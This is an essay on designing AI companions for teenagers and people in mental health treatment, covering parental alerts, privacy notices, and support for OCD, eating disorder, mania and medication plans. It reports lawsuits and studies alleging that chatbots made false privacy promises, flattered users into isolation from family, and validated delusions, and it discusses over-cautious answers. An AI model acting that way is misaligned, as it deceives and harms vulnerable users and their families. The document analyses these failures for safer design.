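Clinicians who treat adolescents usually explain privacy at the first appointment, often with a parent in the room. They say they will keep most of what the teenager tells them private, but will have to tell someone if there is a serious risk of suicide or harm to another person, or if someone is abusing the teenager. They then spend part of the visit alone with the teenager. In this approach, called conditional confidentiality, the clinician promises privacy and explains the exceptions before the person confides anything. If an exception arises, a good clinician tells the teenager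 first and, where it's safe, works out with them what to tell the parent.

The young people in *A qualitative study exploring youth’s experiences* described providers who went over confidentiality again during sessions, asked whether they wanted a caregiver present, and agreed with them in advance what to discuss in front of that caregiver.

The best-known test of confidentiality promises is a randomized trial that Ford, Millstein and colleagues published in 1997. They assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. Students who heard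 a promise were also more likely to say they would seek care in future (67%, compared with 53%).

Students were less willing to return after the conditional promise (62%) than after the complete one (72%), but more willing than when the doctor said nothing about privacy (53%). An honest promise with exceptions therefore seems better than silence. A complete promise would be false in any product that sends alerts, and a teenager who discovered this through an alert might not confide in anyone again. The trial measured what students said they would do after hearing a recording, not what they told their own doctors. More than half of those who heard a promise were still unwilling to disclose.

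Later studies had similar results, though most also measured intentions. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using at least some sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives.

*Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked adolescent men who have sex with men whether they would join trials of drugs that prevent HIV. The more they worried about confidentiality, the less likely they were to take part (r = -0.45, a moderate correlation). More than half thought taking a daily pill would lead their parents to question them about sex, and one expected his family to disown him.

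According to the research review *A Matter of Trust*, even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive subjects with mental health providers, but one study found that most adolescents had never had such a conversation.

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 16 adolescents about four fictional health products. The adolescents worried that the AI would share private information with their parents. The study was tiny and didn't test real products. It is reasonable to expect that clear terms about what stays private will help teenagers confide in a companion, but the size of the effect is unknown.

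A companion can also undermine the company's terms in conversation. According to Tech Times UK, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT promised testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about their conversations. On a linked account that promise is false, even if no alert follows. The companion's answers about privacy should match the notice the teenager accepted, and it should repeat them when a conversation turns serious.

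The terms should also make clear when alerts begin. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the institute's testers received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the controls were fully active. Alerts can take a few hours to start after linking. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Whoever is right, both the parent and the teenager need a visible message when alerts become active, because until then the parent may be relying on alerts that don't work yet.

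### What parents' access to health records has taught

Hospitals faced many of these problems earlier, when they put patients' records online. Proxy access gives a parent a separate login to a child's record. Many American hospitals show parents nearly all of a young child's record, limit them to items such as vaccinations and appointments when the child is around 12 or 13, and end their access when the child turns 18.

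Parents often get around these limits by using the teenager's own login. Ip and colleagues (2021) searched messages sent from adolescents' accounts at three academic children's hospitals for ones that a parent had evidently written. They estimated that guardians had used more than half of the accounts that sent messages. Some of these parents were probably just booking appointments, but they could also have read whatever the hospital had hidden from the parent's login.

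Lab results, medication lists and bills also reveal private information. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teenagers liked the idea of having their own portal but strongly wanted to keep some billing information from their parents. But with strict limits on parents' access, parents of a child with a complex illness may lose access to the record just when they are managing a dozen medicines.

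ChatGPT's rule that parents cannot read conversations has the same weakness as the hospitals' limits, because it doesn't stop a parent from reading a teenager's conversations on an unlocked phone. Joel's father has most of the passwords in the house, so he doesn't need a linked account. A companion can reduce this risk with a separate lock, notification previews that hide the message and a list of recent logins. It should never tell a teenager that a parent "can't see" a conversation that is only hidden from the linked account.

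### Leaving the link

A company could require a parent's permission before a teenager unlinks their account, let the teenager unlink it without telling the parent, or let the teenager unlink it and notify the parent. OpenAI chose the last option. Its head of youth wellbeing, Lauren Jonas, said the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy with giving parents enough information to act, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*.

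Requiring a parent's permission to unlink accounts may be less safe than it looks, because a teenager who cannot leave can open a new account with a false birth date. Fowler's test suggests that the new account may stay in adult mode, and the parent would be watching an account the teenager no longer uses. Letting the teenager unlink without telling the parent respects the teenager's choice but leaves the parent waiting for alerts that will never come. If the parent is notified, the teenager is still free to leave, so their agreement is real, and the parent knows to start a conversation.

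This rule lets a suicidal teenager switch off the alerts in a minute, on the night they might matter. The parent learns that the link has ended, but not that anything is wrong. For users under 16, a company could end the parent's control of settings at once but keep alerts running for another two days, and tell the teenager so. Two days would keep the alerts on through a bad night without forcing anyone to stay linked for long. Users aged 16 and 17 should be able to end both immediately.

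A notice that the link has ended could put Joel in danger, because his father would want to know what he was hiding. California's ban on alerts that could seriously harm a child may not cover such a notice. A company could instead stop sending alerts to the father, keep the link looking normal to him and connect Joel to a helpline for young people. This would deceive a parent, and some teenagers would claim to be in danger just to avoid alerts. A trained person should therefore talk to the teenager soon after the claim, but the alerts should stop before that conversation.

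### Release at 18

ChatGPT notifies the user about a week before it moves an account out of teen mode, and also notifies the linked parent. The link then ends, alerts stop and teen protections switch off, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The user can link with the parent again or name a trusted contact.

The link should end by default, because adults decide who knows what about them. But Hannah may be just as depressed on her 18th birthday as she was the day before. During the week's notice, the company should ask her whether she wants her mother, someone else or nobody to hear about serious danger, without preselecting an answer. It should also ask her to review the settings her mother chose, since most of them carry over unless she changes them.

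A wrong age estimate can end the link too early. If the system classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the parent is notified in advance but cannot correct the error, because only the teenager can verify their age. A teenager who wants to be free of the controls has an incentive not to do so. A company should be able to add protections based on an estimate, but it should need a verified date of birth to end a link that both sides agreed to.

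### A notice for a 15-year-old

Hannah could see this notice when her mother invites her. It assumes the two-day delay and a private way to report an unsafe parent:

> Your mom has asked to link her account to yours. You decide whether to accept. She can't read your chats, but she can change some settings, including when you can use the app. If your chats suggest serious danger, a trained person here may read them and decide whether to alert your mom. If they alert her, we'll tell her what kind of danger, not what you wrote, and we'll tell you too. We could miss something, so you can't count on us to get help. Either of you can unlink at any time. If you do, we'll tell her, and alerts will stop two days later. If involving her could put you in danger, you can tap "Not safe." She won't see that you did.

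Before she sends the invitation, Hannah's mother should read the same explanation of chats, settings and alerts, except for the last paragraph, so that she doesn't expect transcripts or assume Hannah is safe because no alert has come. The last paragraph is left out because a parent like Joel's could use it to check what his child had tapped.

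## How the companion should talk about parents and clinicians

A companion usually hears about a parent or therapist only from the user, often just after an argument. A hurt user will tend to like replies that agree with them. After months of such replies, the user might come to believe that nobody at home understands them. Several families allege that something like this happened to their children.

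### Lawsuits over isolation from family

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that when Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything. They also allege that ChatGPT advised Adam not to open up to his mother about his pain.

In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, arguing that he had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, the allegation about his family could still be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line while advising a boy not to tell his mother.

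The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, sued OpenAI in November 2025. They allege that when he avoided contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to guide people toward real-world support. The case had not gone to trial by early 2026.

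Character.AI faced similar claims earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his family while a character professed love for him. In a Texas case, a 17-year-old had complained to a character about his parents' limits on screen time. It allegedly replied that it wasn't surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse. Character.AI contested Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its characters' output, but in May 2025 a judge let most of the claims proceed. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with families in several states, including Garcia and the Texas plaintiffs, so no jury will decide whether those allegations are true.

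Lawyers pick the most damaging messages, so these complaints don't show how often chatbots talk this way. But a designer can tell that the alleged messages were bad advice without a verdict on what caused a death.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version prohibits any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and neither developers nor users can override this rule (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because the friends never understand. The good reply acknowledges the frustration and asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel. The bad reply agrees that people let you down and suggests turning to the chatbot instead, which is close to what Adam's parents allege.

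Two months later, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments, one of which is to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources. The company also wants its models to take extra care when a teenager asks them to keep secrets about unsafe behavior.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced the latest revision, which is organized around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Hannah could therefore ask for the strongest case against her mother's rules, but the companion should not treat complaints about her mother as a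 request for it.

The other provision concerns choices a user may regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its example of an angry email. The model can help the user reflect before sending it, but should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as their decision. If Hannah wanted to send her mother a furious message at midnight, the companion could ask whether she would rather wait until morning, but it should not turn the message into an apology without telling her.

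Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on judgment. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats fostering isolation as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. It is easier to check a reply against rules, but good judgment may work better in family situations the rules don't cover.

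Anthropic also says much less about minors. It required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, and under the constitution Claude should adjust its behavior when there are signs that a user is younger, without assuming so on thin evidence. OpenAI's principles are more useful for designing a product for teenagers, but with only a general instruction to encourage "trusted" support, the model still has to work out whom a teenager can trust. Joel's case would be difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

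Published rules describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

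### From the first question to a hard conversation

When a conversation turns personal, the companion should first find out who already supports the user. "Does anyone else know about this?" is better than "Have you told your parents?" because it doesn't assume that the parents are safe or matter most. A user might answer that she has a therapist but hasn't mentioned the nights when she can't sleep, which shows both that she has help and what is missing from it.

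Parents also seem to want chatbots to ask before advising. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed twelve simulated exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Most worried that the chatbot missed what lay behind a child's request, for example by failing to clarify what the child intended. They wanted it to look into unclear intentions and, in some cases, defer to a person for support. Each exchange was a single question and reply, so the parents couldn't judge how a chatbot behaves after a child has confided in it for weeks.

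A companion with memory can ask once who is safe at home and remember the answer. But California and New York will soon limit companions' memory for minors, so a companion could recommend a parent whom a teenager had described as violent the day before. With minors, it should therefore not rely on memory, and should ask who is safe before it recommends anyone at home.

If a user asks "can you keep a secret?", the companion should repeat the exceptions in the privacy notice before the user shares the secret. It also shouldn't introduce secrecy itself with phrases like "this is just between us", which make an ordinary conversation feel like something to hide from the family.

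When a user describes a fight, the companion can respond to what happened without judging the other person. If Hannah's mother read out her messages at dinner, the companion can call that humiliating and help Hannah decide what to do about it. It has no basis for calling her mother controlling or a narcissist, and saying so could make the next conversation at home harder. It also shouldn't defend her mother, for instance by insisting she meant well.

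The same restraint applies to therapists. When Hannah says her therapist "doesn't get me," the therapist may be a poor match or may have asked her to try something difficult, or Hannah may have left out what was bothering her. The companion can ask what happened in the session and suggest that she raise the problem at the next one. But if a therapist makes sexual advances or a father hits his son, the companion should say plainly that this is wrong, because treating it as one side of a disagreement would leave the user doubting what they know.

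The companion should never offer itself as a replacement for parents or clinicians. It should not say "you don't need them, you have me", and it should also avoid accurate comparisons that suggest the same thing. A companion is available at three in the morning and Hannah's therapist sees her for only an hour a week, but pointing this out while she is angry with the therapist invites her to choose between them. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with real people and professional help when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support.

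A companion can support a user's relationships by helping them prepare for a conversation they have been putting off. Suppose Hannah wants to tell her therapist about her nightly chats with the companion. The companion could ask what she hopes will happen, what worries her most and how much she wants to share. They could then write an opening that is short enough to say while nervous, if she decides to say it, such as "I've been talking to an AI about our sessions. Can we talk about that?"

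Hannah could also rehearse the conversation, with the companion playing her mother. The companion knows her mother only through Hannah's complaints, so it might play her as harsher than she is and frighten Hannah out of trying. It should ask how her mother usually reacts, play one mild response and one difficult one, and remind Hannah that the real conversation may go differently. A user who is physically afraid of a parent should not rehearse a confrontation.

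### How warm to sound

Designers may worry that this will make the companion sound cold. Kim and colleagues designed their comparison of a warm chatbot with a plainer one to separate style from advice. They used GPT-4.5 to write two conversations, of 175 and 179 words, and showed them in random order. Both chatbots encouraged the ignored student to speak to the group. The warm one added lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", while the plainer one talked about what many students experience.

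The preferences were as follows, leaving out participants who were unsure or wanted to chat with neither:

| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents choosing for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Warm ("relational") | 67% | 53% |
| Plain ("transparent") | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally good | 19% | 18% |

More than half of the parents also chose the warm style, so the generations differed less than the stereotype of cautious parents and trusting teenagers suggests. Adolescents rated the warm chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), trusted it more, and found it more human-like.

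Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the warm and plain chatbots similarly helpful, but this is one of the weaker results. The average helpfulness rating was 4.29 for the warm chatbot and 3.88 for the plain one. That gap was larger than the gap in trust, although only the gap in trust was statistically significant. Adolescents may find a plain style less helpful, but this study could not establish that.

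Adolescents who preferred the warm style had weaker family relationships, as rated by their parents (46.6 against 51.9), and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) than those who preferred the plain style. Both differences are roughly half a standard deviation, on scales where 50 is average and 10 points is one standard deviation. The first group's anxiety was close to average for their age, and the other group's was below average. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Most of the adolescents liked the warm style, so a preference for it is a poor way to identify a child who is struggling.

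The warm conversation combined sympathy with claims to have feelings and promises of lasting support, but a designer could separate these. A companion can tell a boy that being ignored by his group sounds miserable without claiming to be hurt by it or promising to have his back "no matter what happens". California and New York will restrict what chatbots can claim to minors about having human feelings, and the warm chatbot's claim to be proud of the student would probably break those rules. Kim and colleagues did not test sympathy on its own, and neither of their chatbots suggested telling a parent or teacher. The most promising design seems to be a sympathetic companion that avoids such claims and promises and asks who else could help, but they did not test it.

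### When the parent may be the danger

Suppose Joel, who is 17 and afraid of his father, opens a new conversation with "don't tell me to talk to my dad". The companion remembers nothing of what he has said before. A poor reply might be:

> I hear you, but your dad loves you and wants what's best for you. Talking honestly builds trust, so it might help to pick a calm moment and tell him how you feel.

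This reply does the one thing Joel asked the companion not to do. It also makes a claim about his father that the companion can't support, and Joel could get hurt if he followed the advice. The opposite mistake would be to call his father toxic and tell Joel he can bring everything to the companion instead. Joel would like that reply more, but he would still have no adult to help him.

A better reply is short:

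> Okay, I won't. Is he just hard to talk to, or are you worried about what he might do? If you don't feel safe at home tonight, you can tell me and we'll start there. Otherwise, what's going on?

It accepts Joel's limit, which covers one man and no other adult. The question offers an ordinary explanation as well as the frightening one, so Joel can answer honestly without having to call his father an abuser. He can also change the subject. The question is more about his father's behavior and Joel's safety than about Joel's emotions, which may make it easier to defend under New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions.

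If Joel answers that his father only lectures him, the companion can leave his father out and help with the problem. Later, it might offer once to help him plan what to say at home.

If Joel is afraid, the companion should ask whether he is in danger now. If he is, it should first help him get emergency help and find a safe place to go. If he isn't, it can ask which adults he trusts and whether any of them would tell his father. Even a grandmother who loves him may tell his father. A school counselor is often a better choice, but counselors in the United States must report suspected abuse, and Joel should know this before he talks to one. The companion could help him write two sentences asking for a meeting. Before it does, it should ask who else can read Joel's phone, since his father has most of the passwords in the house. If the answer worries Joel, the companion should suggest that he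 speak to the counselor in person.

### When suggesting people becomes a nuisance

Many people confide in a companion because they want to talk without someone sending them elsewhere. If every reply to Hannah ended with advice to tell her mother, she would learn to skip that advice and might miss it the one time it mattered. She could also move to a product with fewer safeguards.

The developers' own documents partly support this objection. In one of the bad replies to a suicidal user in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model first says it is not a therapist, then encourages the user to find one and gives a hotline number. OpenAI wants the model to never quit the conversation and to help the user feel heard. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, if there are no signs that they are at risk.

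These are good reasons to stop repeating the suggestion, but weaker reasons never to make it, because Hannah's mother and therapist can do things for her that a companion can't. A sensible default is to bring up another person once for each problem and then help with the problem itself. The companion should raise it again only if something changes, for example if Hannah mentions that she has stopped eating or that she sees her therapist tomorrow. It should be more persistent when a user refuses help during a suicidal crisis. The default of one suggestion per problem is a judgment, and a company should check it against what users do afterwards.

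Specific suggestions are also less of a nuisance. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The good reply encourages rest and a talk with a mental health professional or "a trusted loved one". For Renata, who has bipolar disorder, the companion could name her sister Paula, provided Renata had asked it to while she was well. If Renata replied that Paula had always been jealous of her, the companion would not need to agree or defend Paula. It could remind Renata that she had asked it to suggest Paula when she wasn't sleeping.

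## Supporting treatment that is already under way

A companion can undo a therapist's work even when it speaks fairly about the therapist. Treatment for some conditions requires people to do things that feel wrong at the time, such as leaving a worry unanswered or eating when they feel full. A kind listener who doesn't know this will often help them avoid these steps.

### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

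People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to relieve the distress through repeated acts (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. For example, a man who fears he hit a cyclist on the way home asks his wife whether he could have done it without noticing. She says no, and he feels better for a few minutes, but then the doubt returns and he asks again.

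The leading treatment, exposure and response prevention, interrupts this cycle. The man drives past cyclists and then doesn't turn back, check the news or ask anyone. If he stays with the doubt for long enough, he learns that he can bear not knowing and that the disaster he expected doesn't come. If a chatbot answers him in two seconds, the doubt ends before he can learn this. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) point out in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that relatives get tired and friends push back, while a user can reword a question to a chatbot until the answer feels right. When relatives do keep answering, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well.

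Some people already turn to AI instead of relatives for reassurance. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI and found 31 in which people described using AI for compulsions. One poster had started asking ChatGPT instead of friends, and suspected that the friends had mistaken this for an improvement in the OCD. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and took those that Reddit ranked as most relevant, so the share is a poor estimate of how common this is among people with OCD. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet shown that reassurance from AI weakens exposure therapy. They base their argument on its similarity to reassurance from relatives, which is reason enough for caution.

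The companion should watch for repetition. It can answer a question about leftover rice once, as it would for anyone. By the fourth version in an evening, a safer reply stops supplying answers and helps with the urge to ask:

> You've asked this a few different ways tonight, and I don't think another answer would help for long. Not knowing is hard. Could you wait five minutes before you ask anyone again? If you and your therapist have a plan for moments like this, we could use it now.

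The delay comes from Karr (2026), a psychologist writing for the International OCD Foundation, who has clients set a timer for five minutes and gradually lengthen the wait. Karr also suggests responding to the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not".

*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that over-cautious health answers are dangerous for people with OCD and anxiety, many of whom don't know they have either condition. If someone asks whether a headache means a tumor and the companion says it can't rule one out, they have a new reason to worry. The companion should therefore give a first answer that is plain and in proportion to the risk, and answer again if the user reports a new symptom.

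### Diet and exercise advice in an eating disorder

People with eating disorders often experience restriction as progress toward a goal, so their requests for a low-calorie meal plan or a way to burn off lunch can look like anyone else's. For someone recovering from anorexia, the dietitian's plan may require more food than feels bearable, and a chatbot that suggests a lighter dinner gives them a reason to abandon that plan. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* warns that even seemingly objective feedback based only on calorie counts can reinforce the disorder.

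In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question once on its own and 16 times with a short profile of the user, and had another AI model grade the replies. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a profile. When a profile disclosed an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models often missed warning signs in the questions themselves, such as slang from pro-anorexia communities. Safety also varied with the user's body size, in a pattern consistent with the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

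A companion may give unsafe advice even when a user discloses an illness. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, older models with prompts such as one from a person with anorexia asking whether they can eat butter. Some prompts falsely claimed a specialist's approval or asked on behalf of a friend. A clinician on the team reviewed 268 replies and marked up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests as unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe. The strongest current products may do much better, but their users can still hide an illness or invent a doctor's permission.

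*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-5 appeared to recognize eating disorders in written case descriptions more consistently than clinicians did. Those descriptions included the symptoms, though, which a user who wants a smaller dinner would leave out. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by specialists for mental health treatment, in which people who used it for four weeks had a larger reduction in eating disorder symptoms than people on a waiting list. This is encouraging for purpose-built products, but it doesn't show that a general assistant would help.

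The companion should not give calorie figures, target weights or ways to make up for eating to a user who has disclosed an eating disorder. It should still talk about food, because blanket refusals deny people useful guidance, as Wang and colleagues argue. If a woman in recovery asks whether she can skip dinner after a big lunch, the companion can remind her that dinner is part of the plan she agreed with her dietitian. It can then ask what makes tonight difficult and offer to talk while she eats. If she has fainted or can't keep food down, she needs medical care that day.

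### Agreement with manic or delusional beliefs

Mania brings confidence, urgency and less need for sleep, so a person who is becoming manic often comes to a chatbot with ambitious plans. An ordinary supportive reply praises the ambition and breaks the plans into steps, which gives the person more to do late at night. In psychosis, someone may see a hidden message in a neighbor's parked car. A chatbot that speculates about what the neighbor wants treats the suspicion as fact and adds detail to it. Clinicians writing for the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) warn that chatbots can extend this kind of reasoning without recognizing where it leads.

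In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots over whole conversations. One AI model played users with five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability and tried to draw unsafe replies from the chatbots. Another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges, scores were highest and rose fastest for simulated psychosis and mania. The risk was greatest when supportive behavior reinforced the process behind the illness, for example when validation strengthened an unusual belief.

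Simulated users with OCD drew the least concerning replies, but ten exchanges are too few to show what happens when someone asks the same question every night for a month. The chatbots also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Companies have since released newer models. The simulated users were designed to cause failures, so the scores don't measure how often real conversations go wrong.

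When the researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply and let the conversation continue, replies over the next five exchanges were also less concerning, but only by about 0.4 points on average. Improving one reply is therefore not enough, and the companion has to keep giving safer ones.

The companion should take the feeling seriously without endorsing the belief. It could tell the man who suspects his neighbor that this sounds frightening and that it sees no reason to think the car is a message, then ask how he has been sleeping. Arguing point by point may only lead him to defend the belief. The companion should also decline to help with steps that are hard to undo, such as confronting the neighbor or emptying a savings account.

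### Advice to change or stop medication

People often have good reasons for wanting to stop a psychiatric drug. Lithium, which helps prevent episodes of bipolar disorder, can cause tremor, thirst and weight gain, and some people feel that it dulls their thinking. But stopping lithium suddenly can bring mania back within weeks, and the risk of suicide rises after people stop, so a sympathetic reply telling them that they know their own body best could put them at risk. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises reducing the dose over at least four weeks, and preferably up to three months. Feeling well is not a reliable reason to stop, since a person may feel well because the drug is working, or unusually well because an episode has begun.

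Telling everyone to keep taking their tablets would also be dangerous, because vomiting, a severe tremor, unsteadiness or confusion can mean that lithium has reached a toxic level. A person with these symptoms needs urgent medical care.

In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, users who wanted permission for risky decisions, or help with them, received some of the most concerning replies, although that category covers much more than medication. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which language models gave unauthorized medical advice. Patients also have reasons to want a person involved. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 24 adults. One had experienced rare side effects from every drug they had taken and wanted a human who knew this history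 to adjust the doses.

A companion can explain a drug's known side effects, ask what is bothering the user and help write a message to the prescriber. It should not suggest a dose, design a schedule for coming off the drug or approve a decision to stop. If the user has already stopped taking it, they should call the prescriber or a pharmacist that day, before restarting the drug.

### Useful work between appointments

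The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) accepts chatbots as a supplement to care from a qualified professional, but not as a replacement. The association wants clinicians to help patients use AI in ways that fit the treatment plan and to encourage them to use it for practice. A patient with social anxiety, for example, might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, but he still has to introduce himself to people. The association also cautions that the studies suggesting benefits tested products made for mental health, not general-purpose chatbots. Its advice does not bind companies, but a designer who ignores it will struggle to win clinicians' trust.

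A companion can still help in many ways. Suppose the therapist treating Hannah, the depressed 15-year-old, has asked her to take a short walk every day. The companion can help her choose a time and ask afterwards how it went. It can also help her note her sleep and mood each evening, and pick the two questions she most wants to ask at her next appointment. Keeping some records does harm, however. A person with an eating disorder shouldn't log calories unless their clinician has asked them to, and a person with OCD may start checking an anxiety score twenty times a day.

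In ChatGPT's first year, some people were already using it to support their therapy. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, analyzed 177 Reddit posts and 9,924 comments from December 2022 to December 2023. Some users in therapy asked ChatGPT what to raise with their therapist, or worked through small worries with it so that they could save the session for larger ones. One gave it daily notes on their treatment and got back a summary of the main themes. Another, whose therapist had suggested positive self-talk, asked ChatGPT to show them how to speak kindly to themselves, which they couldn't manage alone. Users also complained that it agreed too easily and could reinforce their negative beliefs. These accounts come from people who chose to post in a forum about ChatGPT, so they show what people tried but not whether it improved their treatment.

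Practice can turn into reassurance unnoticed. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the user knows when to stop. A patient who drafts a list of exposure exercises and finishes it is practicing, but one who revises the list until it feels "just right" may be performing a compulsion. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy*, a case report, describes a less clear case. A woman with a fear of vomiting answered general knowledge questions from ChatGPT for seven minutes at a time during exposures that made her very anxious. She had first received a 15-minute explanation of the tool's purpose and limits, so that it wouldn't become another way to avoid fear. She reported that her anxiety fell within seconds. Zaboski and colleagues' reasoning suggests that such fast relief might also have cut short what the exposure was meant to teach her, but one case can't show whether it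 did.

### How the companion learns about treatment

A companion can follow a treatment plan only if it knows that one exists. It can find out in three ways:

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions treatment | Needs no setup | The companion may miss it, forget it or get half the story |
| The user enters a care plan | The user decides what it contains and can correct it | The plan may be out of date, mistaken or invented |
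| A clinician configures the companion | The instructions fit the treatment | Someone has to maintain them, and the user may feel watched |

Wang and colleagues found that disclosure made replies safer, which suggests that a mention is worth having. But a companion may not retain it, particularly if the user is a minor in a state that limits companions' memory.

A short care plan can list the exercises the user is practicing, the replies that make things worse, the early signs of relapse and whom to call. The American Psychological Association wants developers to limit companions' memory so that users don't imagine a continuing relationship. A short plan that the user can read and edit partly addresses this concern, because the companion can remember the plan and forget everything else. Users sometimes invent a doctor's approval, so a plan they enter themselves should be able to make the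 companion more careful but never allow it to give riskier advice.

In *TherAIssist*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried a system that clinicians can configure. Art therapy clients make pictures with AI on a canvas, and a chatbot then asks them about the result. The therapist can write the homework task and an encouraging opening message, and choose the principles and sample questions that guide the conversation. In one example, a therapist asks a client who feels misunderstood by her boyfriend to draw the two of them as plants. After reading the homework, the therapist moves the question about the picture's title to the end so that the client can describe the picture first.

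Five therapists and 24 clients used the system for 30 days. The therapists built their own principles and personal style into the chatbots, and both therapists and clients drew on the homework in their sessions. Everyone used the system, so the study can't show whether it improved therapy. The therapists also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, so Renata, who has bipolar disorder, could not have taken part.

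Clinicians who configure a companion need to keep checking that their instructions work. Zaboski and colleagues warn that a company can change how its product behaves at any time, so instructions that once worked may stop working. They also note that models follow instructions imperfectly and that a distressed patient can open a new session without them. For most adults, the best starting point is a plan that they write with their clinician and enter themselves. Full configuration by the clinician makes more sense when a clinic provides the companion and has staff to check it. The user should be able to read every instruction the clinician has given, and should know before starting what the clinician will see.

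### When the user's request conflicts with the plan

The treatment plan should determine what the companion offers by default, but an adult user should decide whether to follow the treatment. A woman with OCD may have told her companion, while calm, not to reassure her about germs. If she demands reassurance at midnight, the companion should keep to her instruction, because she gave it for moments like this. She can still remove the instruction, though the change could take effect the next morning if she agreed to that delay when she set up the plan.

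New facts take priority over the treatment plan. A man with panic attacks who has asked the companion not to discuss his heart still needs emergency care if he describes crushing chest pain unlike his usual attacks. A clinician should not be able to stop the companion from telling a patient how to complain or get a second opinion.

When an adult refuses treatment, the companion should start by presuming that they can decide for themselves, even if the decision seems unwise. It should ask for their reasons, state the main risk once without exaggerating, and offer an alternative, such as asking the prescriber about a lower dose. If the answer is still no, it should stop arguing and stay willing to talk. It should not contact the psychiatrist behind the user's back. But respecting the user's right to decide doesn't require the companion to help carry out the decision, for example by writing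 a schedule for stopping a drug.

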